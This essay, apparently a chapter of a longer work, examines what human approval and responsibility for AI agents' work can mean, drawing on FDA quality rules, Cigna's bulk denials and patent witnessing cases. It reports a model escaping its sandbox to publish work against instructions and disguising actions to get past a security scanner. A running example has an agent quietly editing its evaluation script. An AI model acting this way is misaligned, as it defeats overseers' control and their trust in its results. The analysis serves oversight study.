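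An approver with the proper authority can still give a defective approval if she does not know what she is approving or skips a check that others rely on her to make. How much she has to check depends on her role. A hospital director approving the purchase of a scanner is not expected to judge its images, since the radiologists have done that, but she is expected to know whether the hospital can afford it. A promise to take responsibility for something is defective if the signer has no means of keeping it.

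### The quality unit's power to refuse

The GMP rule *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) requires a drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also has the authority to review production records to make sure that there were no errors or that the company fully investigated any that occurred. Even when another company makes the drug under contract, the manufacturer's unit decides whether to accept it.

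Section 211.22(c) of the FDA rules makes the quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. Section 211.192 requires the unit to review and approve all of a batch's production and control records before the company releases the batch. Approval here includes review, so a member of the unit who signs the records unread has not done what the rule requires, even if her signature leads the company to release the batch.

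If a batch's records contain an unexplained discrepancy, the unit cannot simply approve the batch. Section 211.192 requires the company to investigate the discrepancy thoroughly, extend the investigation to other batches that may have the same problem, and write down its conclusions. Suppose a batch should yield 100,000 tablets, give or take 3%, and the workers count 92,000. Even if every tablet they test is fine, the company has to find out why the count is low, because someone may have weighed out too little of an ingredient.

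The changed evaluation script in the test case is a discrepancy of this kind. If someone noticed the change, a laboratory that followed the same practice would have to explain it and find out which runs it affected before anyone approved the result.

### A drug company that relied on AI agents

In October 2025, FDA investigators spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. Its products included remedies for shingles and genital herpes. The firm told the investigators it used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written drug specifications, procedures and master production records.

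In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated April 2, FDA objected that the firm had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and GMP compliance, which it called a violation of section 211.22(c). The investigators also found that the firm had not validated its manufacturing process before distributing its drugs. The firm replied that it had not known the law required this, because the AI agent never told it.

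Merely reading the documents would probably not have helped. A reader may question a wrong temperature in a procedure, but only someone who already knows the law will notice that a legal requirement is missing. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quotes a lawyer, Kalie Richardson, who reached a similar conclusion. She thought the problem was that nobody had reviewed the drafts and that nobody at the firm knew enough about GMP to see what was wrong with them. She did not think the FDA objected to drafting documents with AI.

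Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. The FDA wrote that if the company starts again and uses AI for GMP work, "any output or recommendations from an AI agent must be reviewed and cleared" by an authorised human in the quality unit. The agency also reminded the owner that she is responsible for the quality of her drugs regardless of any agreement with a contractor. It did not explicitly say the same about AI, but the principle presumably also prevents a firm from passing its responsibility to software.

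This was apparently the FDA's first warning letter to explicitly address AI in drug manufacturing, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*. James Boiani, a lawyer quoted there, considered it a traditional case about a quality unit that failed to oversee production, with AI heavily involved. The other violations support his reading. Investigators saw insects and leaves in the facility, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. The quality unit also hadn't ensured that anyone reviewed the batch records before release. Such an extreme case is a poor guide to how the FDA would treat a competent unit that had read the agents' drafts in a hurry.

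#### How much review the FDA expects

Michael Davis, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, repeated the requirement in the spring of 2026. He said that an "expert human representative" of the quality unit must review, clear and authorise any AI output "before it can be acted upon", according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). The FDA would treat over-reliance on AI as a violation.

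"Expert" is a stricter requirement than the letter's "authorized" person. It suits the Purolea case, in which the owner presumably had the necessary authority but not the knowledge. "Before it can be acted upon" is harder to apply to agents, because an agent constantly acts on its own output. Taken literally, Davis's condition would require a person to clear every step, so no agent could work alone for 20 hours. He was probably thinking of documents such as manufacturing procedures, which a company can easily hold back until someone has approved them.

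The National Law Review article raises the question of how much review is required. The FDA might accept less review of a tool that a company has shown to be more reliable, which would encourage companies to develop better tools. But unless the agency says so, quality staff have good reason not to cut back on review, since they could be held responsible for a violation.

The FDA's 2008 policy on automated production equipment suggests one approach. It let companies decide how much a person checked, but it still required a check. The FDA may be less flexible about an agent that writes new procedures than it was about a machine that weighs powder.

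*FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, advises companies to define their sign-off requirements and to keep audit trails that show human reviewers finding and fixing gaps in AI-generated documents. This is sensible because approvals alone reveal little about the approver. If a quality unit has approved 500 drafts and never sent one back, the drafts may be excellent or the unit may not be reading them. A few rejected drafts, with reasons, would at least show that the unit sometimes refuses approval.

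An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official correspondence and other public documents, except statutory ones. RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward* reported that the FDA has made the change, so anyone looking for later FDA action has to search for the new term.

National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) summarises a November 16 announcement in which the FDA, using the new name, listed ways its own staff will use the technology, such as screening imports and detecting contaminants. The FDA stated that the outputs will inform its experts' analysis and not replace it. That position is similar to what the agency asked of Purolea, but it does not establish how much review is enough for a drug manufacturer.

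### Approving the task, the agent's conduct and the result

A person who signs "I approve this" under an agent's report could mean that she approved the task beforehand, that she approves of what the agent did, or that she accepts the result. A good reason for one of these may not be a reason for another. If the agent follows every instruction but does too few runs to settle the question, she can approve of its conduct and still reject its conclusion.

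OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that got a good result by unacceptable means. The company was evaluating a model built to work alone for very long periods. Its task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent found a better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the small model.

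OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was working in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block access to the outside world. After an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox, got past the restrictions and opened a public pull request.

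OpenAI had approved the task and the use of Slack, but not the escape from the sandbox or the publication. It quickly closed the request. By then other participants had seen the method and were using it in their own submissions, and six successive records cite the request. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, another developer's model, which also credited the source. These participants accepted the result with good reason, because the method worked. Accepting it did not mean they approved of how it had become public, which they may not have known.

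Many AI assistants ask the user for permission before a sensitive action, but approving actions one at a time does not solve the problem. In another case at OpenAI, the same model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A user who clicked "allow" at each step would have approved every action without considering where they led.

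The company paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows its work from start to finish. The monitor can stop a session and alert the user, who then decides whether the model may continue. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low in severity.

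A pause like this gives the user a real chance to refuse if the monitor stops the agent in the right place. OpenAI designed its monitor to look for signs that a model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The agent in the test case was free to edit the evaluation script, so such a monitor might well have let the edit pass.

### Approving thousands of decisions at once

An approver also needs time to refuse. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, rejected claims for payment. An algorithm called PXDX compared each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that were not on an approved list. The doctors then signed the denials electronically in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months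 of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, while a full-time employee works about 320 hours in eight weeks.

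Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Two years later, after patients had sued, Cigna stated in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before they approved a denial. This description does not mention the patient's medical records. Cigna also disputed the figure of 1.2 seconds but did not offer another.

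One can defend bulk approval as applying a rule that someone has already examined carefully. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the list, told ProPublica that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. If doctors have studied the evidence and concluded that a test is useless for a certain illness, they would gain little by studying that evidence again for each of 10,000 patients. A second or two may be enough to see that a diagnosis is not on the list. Similarly, a teacher can approve an answer key once and let a machine mark the exams.

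This defence fails when a case differs from the others in a way the rule does not cover. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in a Maryland man with bone pain. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it is hard to see how he could have documented one without a test. An outside doctor then read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Few such mistakes would come to light, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial.

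A medical director signed the denial letter, so the patient could reasonably assume that a doctor had considered his case. Cigna points out that its PXDX letters named the coverage policy behind the decision and explained how to appeal. But the patient could not learn from the policy's name how little of his case the doctor may have seen. The letter could have explained that Cigna's doctors had approved a list and that a computer had found his test missing from it.

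The lawsuit has not yet established what the doctors did. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found no evidence that PXDX had been used for three of the six named patients. He let the other three pursue their claim that Cigna had breached its duty to them. The legal news site Mondaq explained that the terms of the health plans required a "medical director" to decide whether care was medically necessary. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not confirm them. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on October 30 the patients asked the court to let them represent 3 million people.

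The researcher could approve 48 runs with one signature if the same method applied to all of them. She might study an evaluation script, approve it, and then accept every score it produced. But her approval would cover only the script she had studied, so if the agent replaced it halfway through, she would not have approved the runs that the new script scored.

### Who answers for what an agent did

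The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, including knowledge of how it would behave. For example, a drill's manufacturer is responsible for the damage if the drill breaks in normal use, but the user is responsible for drilling through a water pipe. A machine that learns from experience may do something that neither its manufacturer nor its user could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either of them for the resulting harm, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

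The test case has the same structure, whether or not the agent learns while it works. The researcher did not foresee that the agent would change the evaluation script. The company that developed the agent had never heard of her experiment.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, in which people blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes. Elish emphasised that pilots of highly automated aircraft get little practice flying by hand, and that these pilots had to take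 over suddenly in a confusing situation.

A laboratory can formally close the responsibility gap by requiring a person to sign every agent's report. But if the signer has 90 minutes for each report and no right to delay it, she is there mainly to take the blame.

Engineers avoid this by restricting what a person may sign. In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a personal seal on plans for structures such as bridges and buildings. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to sign plans unless they directed and controlled the preparation. State licensing laws have similar rules. The engineer may leave drawings and calculations to staff or software, but she has to direct the work as it is being done, when she can still change it.

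Engineers can lose their licence over drawings they sealed. In 1981 two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, which doubled the load on a critical connection. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the new connection would hold. The engineers argued that designing the connection was the fabricator's job, but Missouri revoked the licences of both the project engineer and the engineer who had sealed the structural drawings.

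Under the engineers' rule, the researcher could not seal the agent's report, because she gave one instruction at the start and saw nothing more until the agent had finished.

#### Whether responsibility without control is empty

Some would go further and say that the researcher cannot take responsibility at all. Signing a statement of responsibility for tomorrow's weather would help nobody, because the signer cannot affect the weather. The researcher did not choose the agent's code, watch it run or read it. Her signature cannot change what the agent did, and it may reassure people who ought to be worried.

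But she does control whether anyone uses the result. If the report's number is wrong, it misleads nobody else while the report sits in her folder. She can have the models scored again, ask a colleague for help, or refuse to pass the report on. A restaurant owner can answer for serving wild mushrooms even though she has no control over how they grow. In the same way, the researcher can answer for relying on the 12.9% even though she could not have predicted how the agent would calculate it.

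This reply does not apply to OpenAI's model, which had published its method before anyone could decide whether to release it. The people who built the sandbox and chose what the model could access had control over that harm, so they are better placed to answer for it than whoever typed in the task.

The reply also depends on the researcher being free to refuse. A Cigna doctor could presumably have declined to sign any particular denial, but signing one every 1.2 seconds left hardly any time to find a reason to decline. The researcher needs enough time to find a reason for refusing, enough knowledge to recognise it, and a laboratory that will accept her decision. Without these, she has no real choice about whether to use the result.

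### What the researcher could approve and answer for

The researcher entered the goal, so she can truthfully say she approved the task. But she cannot honestly approve everything the agent did, because she does not know that it changed the evaluation script. If she knew, she would want to hear the reason before deciding whether to approve the change.

Whether she can approve the result depends on what her approval would permit. If she has the authority to decide what her group does next, she could honestly approve a second test of the filter, using an evaluation script the agent cannot edit. Her 90 minutes of reading are enough for that, since a mistake would waste only some computing time and the second test would probably expose it.

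But if she approved the filter for the laboratory's main model, or the 12.9% for publication, her colleagues would rely on her to have made sure that the scores were comparable, and she has not. The word "approved" beside her name would look the same in all these cases, so a reader needs to know what she approved and for what purpose.

She may be able to sign "I am responsible for this" as a promise, even though she has read only five logs. To keep that promise, she needs the laboratory to preserve the code, logs and trained models, and she may need a colleague to help her understand them. Then, if someone later asks why ten runs used a different script, she can find out, have the models scored again and publish the answer.

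She cannot honestly promise this if the laboratory deletes the logs after a month or gives her 30 more reports to sign the next day. Part 11 requires drug companies to have policies that hold people accountable for their signatures, but such a policy would not restore the deleted logs. She also cannot promise to bear every cost. If the laboratory spends $2 million training a model with a useless filter, she can explain the mistake, but the laboratory will have to absorb the loss.

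A reader learns from her promise whom to ask about the 12.9%, but gets little reason to believe the figure. A reader who sees only the word "responsible" may assume that she was in charge of the work throughout and had checked it. To prevent this, she would have to add that she has read five of the 48 logs and none of the code.

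## The notebook witness who "read and understood"

The sentence "I read and understood this" comes from the patent custom of having a colleague sign and date an inventor's notebook pages. *Laboratory Record Keeping* (1997), a legal advice article in Nature Biotechnology, says at least one witness should sign every page as soon as possible after the inventor writes it. The witness should know the field well enough to follow the page and be easy to reach for several years, because he may have to testify. Co-inventors don't qualify, since they stand to gain from the patent. A technician who carried out the experiments but did not contribute to the idea makes a good witness, as does a supervisor who watched the work.

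The article also advises inventors to write in permanent ink and mark any page they leave blank, since gaps make people suspect tampering. When they attach a printout, they should sign across its edge so that the signature runs onto the page beneath. They should also write down a conclusion if they can, because recognising that an invention works is part of completing it.

### Why inventors needed witnesses

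Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, while most other countries gave it to the first to apply. If two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had been first. The party that first reduced the invention to practice, which means making it and showing that it works, normally won. The other party could still win by proving that it had conceived the invention earlier and had then worked on it with reasonable diligence. A party that could not prove an earlier date had to rely on its filing date.

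*Laboratory Record Keeping* illustrates the stakes with an invented chemist, Bob Clark, whose notebooks say he made a promising cancer drug on January 15, 1995. A rival company proves that it made the same compound on April 1. Clark's notebooks don't meet the standard of proof, and the earliest date his employer can establish is June 1. The rival gets the patent and earns about $20 million a year from it.

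Clark could not have saved the case by testifying. American courts have long required independent evidence to corroborate an inventor's account. The patent law firm Oblon regards *Mergenthaler v. Scudder* (1897) as the classic opinion on the point. The requirement is meant to prevent fraud, but the Federal Circuit explained in *Medichem, S.A. v. Rolabo, S.L.* (2006) that even the most credible inventor needs corroboration, and that one co-inventor cannot supply it for another.

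### Three things a witness may attest

Suppose a chemist writes on Monday that she made a new compound and that it melted at 80°C. On Tuesday a colleague reads the page and signs it. He can attest that the page existed on Tuesday and, if he knows enough chemistry, that he understood it. But he can attest to the result only if he was at the bench on Monday or has since tested the compound himself.

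A colleague who signs a notebook page as "read and understood" confirms that the page existed and that they understood it, but not that anyone made the compound it describes, which is often what the inventor most needs to prove.

### Hahn v. Wong

Stephen Hahn and Robert Kirchhoff of Dow Chemical claimed the same polymer as Pui Wong, who had assigned his rights to Shell. Wong filed on December 23, 1985. Hahn's notebooks described how he had made and analysed such polymers, and David Hughes, a project leader at Dow with a master's degree in chemistry, had signed them as a witness. By signing the printed statement, which was fuller than usual, Hughes declared that he had read pages 6 to 32 and understood their subject matter, and that the entries were in Hahn's handwriting. The date beside his name was October 10, 1984, more than 14 months before Wong filed.

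In *Hahn et al. v. Wong* (1989), Dow submitted affidavits from Hahn, Hughes and William Harris, another chemist who had read one of the pages. Five of the seven members of the Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences who heard the case found this evidence inadequate. Hughes and Harris established that the pages existed, but neither explained how he could know that Hahn had done the work. The majority also didn't accept the date, because neither witness stated in his affidavit when he had read the pages, and there was no testimony to explain the date beside Hughes's signature.

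According to a 1959 decision that the Board quoted, scientists accept one another's reports on faith until somebody disproves them, but the law cannot, because every inventor considers himself honest and "certainly more than his opponent". The decision recommended that researchers share a laboratory with someone else, as some companies already required.

Dow tried to add evidence. Its lawyers admitted they had not fully appreciated the need for corroboration independent of the inventor, and the majority replied that ignorance of the law was no excuse. Wong won without a full hearing.

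The dissenting members would have let Dow continue. They thought Hahn could hardly have obtained the infrared spectrum in his notebook without having the polymer, since each compound has a distinctive spectrum. They also thought it unreasonable to suppose that Hughes had signed on any day but the one written beside his name. Dow was a large company with an organised research program, numbered notebooks and regular witnessing, which would make a record difficult to invent afterwards.

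The Federal Circuit upheld the majority's decision later that year. Gholz (1991), in *A Critique Of Recent Opinions Of The Federal Circuit In Patent Interferences*, quotes the court's conclusion that the witnesses "established only that those pages existed on a certain date". They had neither said that anyone performed the experiments nor explained the graphs. The parties disagreed about whether the spectra showed the right compound, so the court wanted someone other than the inventor to interpret them. Gholz, a patent lawyer, asked how much a "read and understood" signature helps an inventor prove reduction to practice, and answered "not very much".

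Hughes was evidently qualified to understand what he read, but a chemist can understand a clear description of an experiment that never took place.

### What the witness has to have seen

Even a witness who was in the room may not have seen enough to corroborate the work. In Senkus v. Johnston (1948), Murray Senkus, a research chemist at Commercial Solvents Corporation, claimed compounds he had made from formaldehyde and certain other chemicals. His opponent conceded that Senkus had the idea first and had done everything one could expect of a research chemist, but Senkus lost because the court found too little corroboration that he had carried it out.

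A man who worked in Senkus's laboratory testified that he had seen Senkus weigh one of the ingredients into a flask. At other times he had smelled formaldehyde while a mixture was distilling, and had seen white crystals that he understood to be the product. He gave no dates and could not describe any single experiment from the weighing to the crystals. Another witness had mixed the ingredients himself at Senkus's suggestion, but only as a step towards a different product, and nobody had analysed the result. The court refused to relax the rule for industrial laboratories, remarking that large companies know patent law and can easily arrange for someone to watch.

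In *Reese v. Hurst* (1981), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals compared a witness who had read about an experiment with one who had performed it. The invention recovered uranium from the phosphoric acid that fertiliser plants produce. An organic liquid takes up the uranium, and then a stronger acid containing dissolved iron strips it out.

Stanton Reese and Herbert Katz claimed that Katz had done this by May 29, 1969. Katz had worked alone and in secret. Nobody had witnessed his notebooks, and as far as the court could tell, nobody else had seen them until after the dispute began. The inventors relied mainly on Walton Rodger, Reese's business partner. At a lunch on June 9, Katz told Rodger about a colour change that indicated success, and Rodger replied that he would be happier when he saw some analytical results. In August, Rodger read letters with those results and found them broadly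 convincing.

When Rodger testified that the results substantiated what the inventors "had observed", the opposing lawyer objected that he could not know what they had observed. Rodger corrected himself to "What they reported to me." The court followed the same reasoning and found that Rodger could not corroborate the tests, because everything he knew about them came from Katz. An outside laboratory had analysed Katz's samples, but it didn't know how he had produced them, and he might have used a different process.

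The rival inventors, Fred Hurst and David Crouse, could rely on William Howerton, a laboratory assistant. On June 13, 1969, Howerton took a sample from Hurst's equipment, ran three stripping tests and recorded them in his own notebook. The laboratory's analytical division logged the samples the same day. With dissolved iron in the acid, 33% of the uranium came out, compared with about 7.6% without it. Hurst and Crouse won, although Katz claimed to have succeeded two weeks earlier. Howerton had not written down that the test was a success, but this did not matter because its success was clear from the numbers.

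Rodger's evidence did have some value. He could describe the process in detail and was sure that Reese and Katz had told him about it by May 28, and the Board accepted that they had conceived the invention by then. Conception requires the idea but not a working process, so a colleague who understood the idea on a certain day can prove that the inventor had it by then. For the same reason, a "read and understood" signature is better evidence of conception than of reduction to practice. The Federal Circuit confirmed in *Singh v. Brake* (2000) that conception needs less corroboration than reduction to practice. The biologist in that case relied on notebook entries and on his orders for custom-made DNA, and a chemist testified to making one of the pieces.

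### When the witness does not testify

Medichem and Rolabo, two drug companies in Barcelona, both claimed a process for making loratadine, the active ingredient of the allergy medicine Claritin. Rolabo filed first, in February 1997, but Medichem said it had carried out the process in the spring of 1996. The trial court believed Medichem's inventors, but the Federal Circuit reversed its decision in 2006.

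Medichem's dated spectra showed that it had loratadine in 1996, but not how the loratadine was made. Because Medichem claimed a way of making the compound, the spectra were less useful than they would have been for a claim to the compound itself. The inventors' own notebooks had no witnesses.

That left the notebook of Lola Casas, an employee who was not an inventor and who had supposedly run the decisive experiment. Her notebook had dates but no signatures. One of the inventors testified that she and Casas had written in each other's notebooks, so the court had to rely on an inventor to identify Casas's entries. Casas could have identified them herself, but she did not testify. Medichem had also admitted to backdating other documents. The court concluded that the notebook had minimal value and that the evidence as a whole was legally insufficient.

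The court explained that a judge may consider an unwitnessed notebook without corroboration, because anyone can see what is on the page. But the notebook cannot prove reduction to practice on its own. In *Gortatowsky v. Anwar* (1971), the court found too little evidence even that the notebook had existed at the time the inventor claimed. A witness's signature could have helped establish this, if the witness was available to confirm it.

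### Proof of an idea and proof of steady work

Brown v. Barbacid was a dispute over a test for cancer drugs that identifies substances that block an enzyme involved in cell growth. Mariano Barbacid and a colleague had a working test by March 6, 1990. Michael Brown, Joseph Goldstein and Yuval Reiss filed their application later, on April 18, but claimed to have been first because Reiss had run the complete test on September 25, 1989 and recorded it in his notebook.

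Another scientist, Patrick Casey, remembered Reiss showing him a September 20 experiment, which did not yet include a blocking substance. Casey was absorbed in his own research for about a month afterwards. By around the end of October he knew that Reiss had blocked the enzyme, but he did not claim to have seen the September 25 results or discussed that experiment.

In *Brown v. Barbacid* (2002), the Federal Circuit held that Casey's testimony could not corroborate a successful test in September, but did show that Reiss had the idea before November. Brown's team therefore had the earlier conception and could win if they had worked diligently from March 6 until they filed.

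To prove this, they turned to Debra Morgan, who worked in the laboratory. She submitted 38 pages of her notebook and a declaration explaining which tests she had done and when. Together with Reiss's records, her pages covered all but six days of the period, no two of them consecutive. The Board rejected her evidence because it could not tell from the pages what the experiments were for. The Federal Circuit reversed in *Brown v. Barbacid* (2006). The court said the Board should have read the notebook as an experienced scientist would, and that a scientist doesn't need to restate the purpose of the research on every page.

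Morgan, like Howerton, was describing work she had done herself. The court was also more flexible because the issue was diligence. It noted that inventors had proved diligence in earlier cases by ordering glassware, looking for a construction company or having a lawyer draft the patent application.

### The rule of reason and its critics

Courts judge corroboration by a "rule of reason", considering all the relevant evidence together to decide whether the inventor's account is credible. No single document has to prove the entire account, and nobody needs to have watched the inventor work. Purchase orders, progress reports, meeting notes and the records of an analytical laboratory may all count. But some of the evidence has to come from a source other than the inventor and relate to the facts in dispute. Katz's samples failed this test because the laboratory that analysed them knew nothing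 about his process.

Inventors can satisfy the rule with few documents, as Agilent did in a dispute with Dionex, another maker of laboratory instruments. Agilent had to prove that its co-inventor Wolfgang Kretz had made the invention work before December 4, 2007, the earliest conception date Dionex claimed. Two co-workers who had worked near Kretz, Manfred Berndt and Martin Bäuerle, testified that he had successfully tested a prototype by June 1 of that year (Harness IP, *Corroboration of Reduction to Practice Supported Under the Rule of Reason*). The Board accepted the testimony, and the Federal Circuit upheld its decision in January 2023. Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Only Minimal Evidence Needed to Satisfy Corroboration Requirement* (2023) calls the evidence "seemingly minimal".

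Critics complain that similar evidence succeeds in one case and fails in another. Senkus also had a colleague who worked near him and remembered his experiments. In Grasselli v. Dewing (1976), a court accepted that a knowledgeable witness's dated signature on a notebook page can be corroborating evidence, especially in an organised research program. The dissenters in Hahn relied on that decision, but the majority reached the opposite result about a knowledgeable witness at Dow.

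Some of the differences have good explanations. Agilent's witnesses testified that a particular test had succeeded by a particular date, whereas Senkus's colleague had pieced together his account from a weighing, a smell and some crystals on different occasions. Appeal courts also defer to the Board on questions of fact, so judges may uphold findings they would not have made themselves. Hahn is harder to reconcile with Grasselli. The Federal Circuit appears to have wanted a witness who could say something about the experiment, however careful the company's notebook system was.

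Reese also objected that the courts had been lenient towards large organisations with organised research programs. His small company had no laboratory or employees, and he argued that it could not afford to have somebody else confirm every step. The court replied that preventing fraud matters regardless of a company's size. This answers the legal argument, but witnesses are still easier to find in a laboratory with 50 chemists than in one with two.

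The clearest conflict arose in 1999 over witnesses who claim that someone else's patent is invalid because they or others had the invention first. In Thomson v. Quixote, the Federal Circuit required corroboration only if the witness was an inventor who stood to gain from the case. Wiggin's *Corroboration Conundrum Revisited* said this seemed to depart from the court's own precedent. Later that year, in Finnigan v. International Trade Commission, another panel with at least one of the same judges required corroboration even from a witness with no stake in the outcome.

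A flexible rule lets an inventor win with an imperfect notebook, but it also means that nobody can know, when a colleague signs a page, whether the signature will be enough.

### What changed on March 16, 2013

The America Invents Act of 2011 moved the United States to a first-inventor-to-file system, which applies to applications whose claims all date from March 16, 2013 or later. If two people independently make the same invention, the patent now generally goes to the one who filed first. In the hypothetical case of Bob Clark, the rival company had filed about eight months before his employer. Under the new system, the rival would win on that basis alone, and the patent office would have no reason to examine Clark's notebooks.

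Interferences over older applications continue. In May 2025, the Federal Circuit partly set aside a decision in the dispute between the University of California and the Broad Institute over CRISPR gene editing. The university claims to have conceived the invention on March 1, 2012. According to Anderson, Sahlsten and McLaughlan, the court found that the Board had applied the wrong legal standard for conception, partly by relying on the scientists' doubts about whether their experiments would work in human cells.

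The new system still requires the applicant to be an inventor, so someone who learned of an invention from another person cannot obtain the patent by filing first. The true inventor can challenge such an application in a derivation proceeding. Lerner David's *Federal Circuit Affirms First Filer Determination* explains that the challenger must show that he conceived the invention and communicated it to the applicant before the application was filed, and that the applicant can answer by proving that he conceived it independently before receiving that communication.

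The Federal Circuit reviewed a derivation proceeding for the first time in Global Health Solutions v. Selner, decided on August 26, 2025. Marc Selner and Bradley Burnam, the founder of Global Health Solutions, had once worked together, and both claimed to have invented a method of preparing a wound ointment. Selner filed for a patent first. Sterne Kessler's *Global Health Sols. LLC v. Selner* recounts that Burnam had emailed the invention to Selner by the afternoon of February 14, 2014, but that Selner had described it in an email to Burnam earlier that day.

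Selner won. The Board had asked which man conceived the invention first, which the Federal Circuit considered a harmless mistake, as Crouch (2025) explains in *Love Letters Gone Wrong*. The Board should have asked whether Selner had the idea before Burnam told him about it. Selner would still have won if Burnam had thought of the ointment in January and kept it to himself until that afternoon.

No colleague had to sign a page for Selner. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Affirms PTAB in First Ever Review of AIA Derivation Proceeding* reports that the evidence included the emails and the metadata from his account. Emails are not always enough. In Apator v. Kamstrup, a 2018 case under the older law, an inventor offered emails with attachments and some drawings. The emails did not name the attachments, and only the inventor's own declaration identified them as the drawings. The law firm Finnegan reports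 that the Federal Circuit held that this evidence depended on the inventor alone. Selner's email, by contrast, itself described the invention, and it had gone to the man who later opposed him.

Corroboration also remains important when someone claims to be a missing co-inventor. In Stern v. Trustees of Columbia University (2006), which the Federal Circuit cited in Medichem, the court found a claimant's laboratory notebooks insufficient because nobody had witnessed them. The requirement still applies to people who testify that an invention was in use before someone else patented it.

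### Whether witnessing is still worth the trouble

*Laboratory Record Keeping* based its advice on the first-to-invent system. A company that wants a patent today will usually gain more by filing quickly than by having every page witnessed. Crouch describes derivation proceedings as narrow and rare exceptions, so few notebooks will be needed in one.

A witness's signature takes little effort, though, and it can still help an inventor who later has to prove that an idea was hers. "Read and understood" suits this purpose fairly well, because the dispute is likely to be about who had the idea and when. A laboratory with few resources could reasonably reserve the practice for pages that contain a new idea. A colleague who watched an experiment should add that he did, since that is the most valuable part of what he knows and "read and understood" leaves it out.

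In 1997 neither the patent office nor the courts had settled how to treat electronic records, and the advice was to print them and attach the printouts to a bound notebook. Selner's case shows that an electronic record can now serve as evidence without this step. A date is most persuasive if the inventor cannot change it, so a record held by someone else, or a timestamp from an outside service, is better than a date the inventor typed. But a colleague learns the same thing from reading an electronic notebook as from reading a paper one, and clicking "read and understood" doesn't mean he saw the experiment.

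### Reading an agent's report

The researcher could sign the agent's five-page report to say she had read it, and her dated signature would be some evidence that the report existed that day. She could add "and understood" if she meant only the report's claim that the filter lowered the error. She does not understand how the agent arrived at its figures, because she has not read the code.

Her position is much like Rodger's after he read Katz's letters. He knew the process well and had seen results that seemed to confirm it, but he had to correct "observed" to "reported". The researcher can likewise attest to what the agent reported. She could honestly sign "I read the agent's five-page report and understood its description of the result". From that, a later reader would learn that someone able to follow the description had read it, but not whether the filter works.

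## Witnessing an agent's run with people and with machine records

Nobody saw the agent change the evaluation script. A notebook witness can attest that a page existed on a certain date, that the experiment took place, or that someone who knew the field could understand the page. When the experiment runs on a computer, each of these claims may need a different witness, and a machine record is better proof of the date than a colleague's signature.

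### Proving that a file existed on a certain date

A hash, the short value that PIC/S suggests printing on a signature page, can also show whether a log has changed. The common hash function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash has no date, though, and the researcher could compute one today or next year. She needs an outsider to date it. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out a standard procedure for this, RFC 3161:

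1. The researcher's computer hashes the log and sends the hash to a time-stamping authority, a service with a reliable clock. It can add a nonce, a large random number that it uses only once.
2. The authority checks that it recognises the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It must not examine the hash any further, and it never receives the log.
3. The authority puts the hash, the time, a serial number and the nonce into a token. It signs the token with a secret key that it uses for nothing else.
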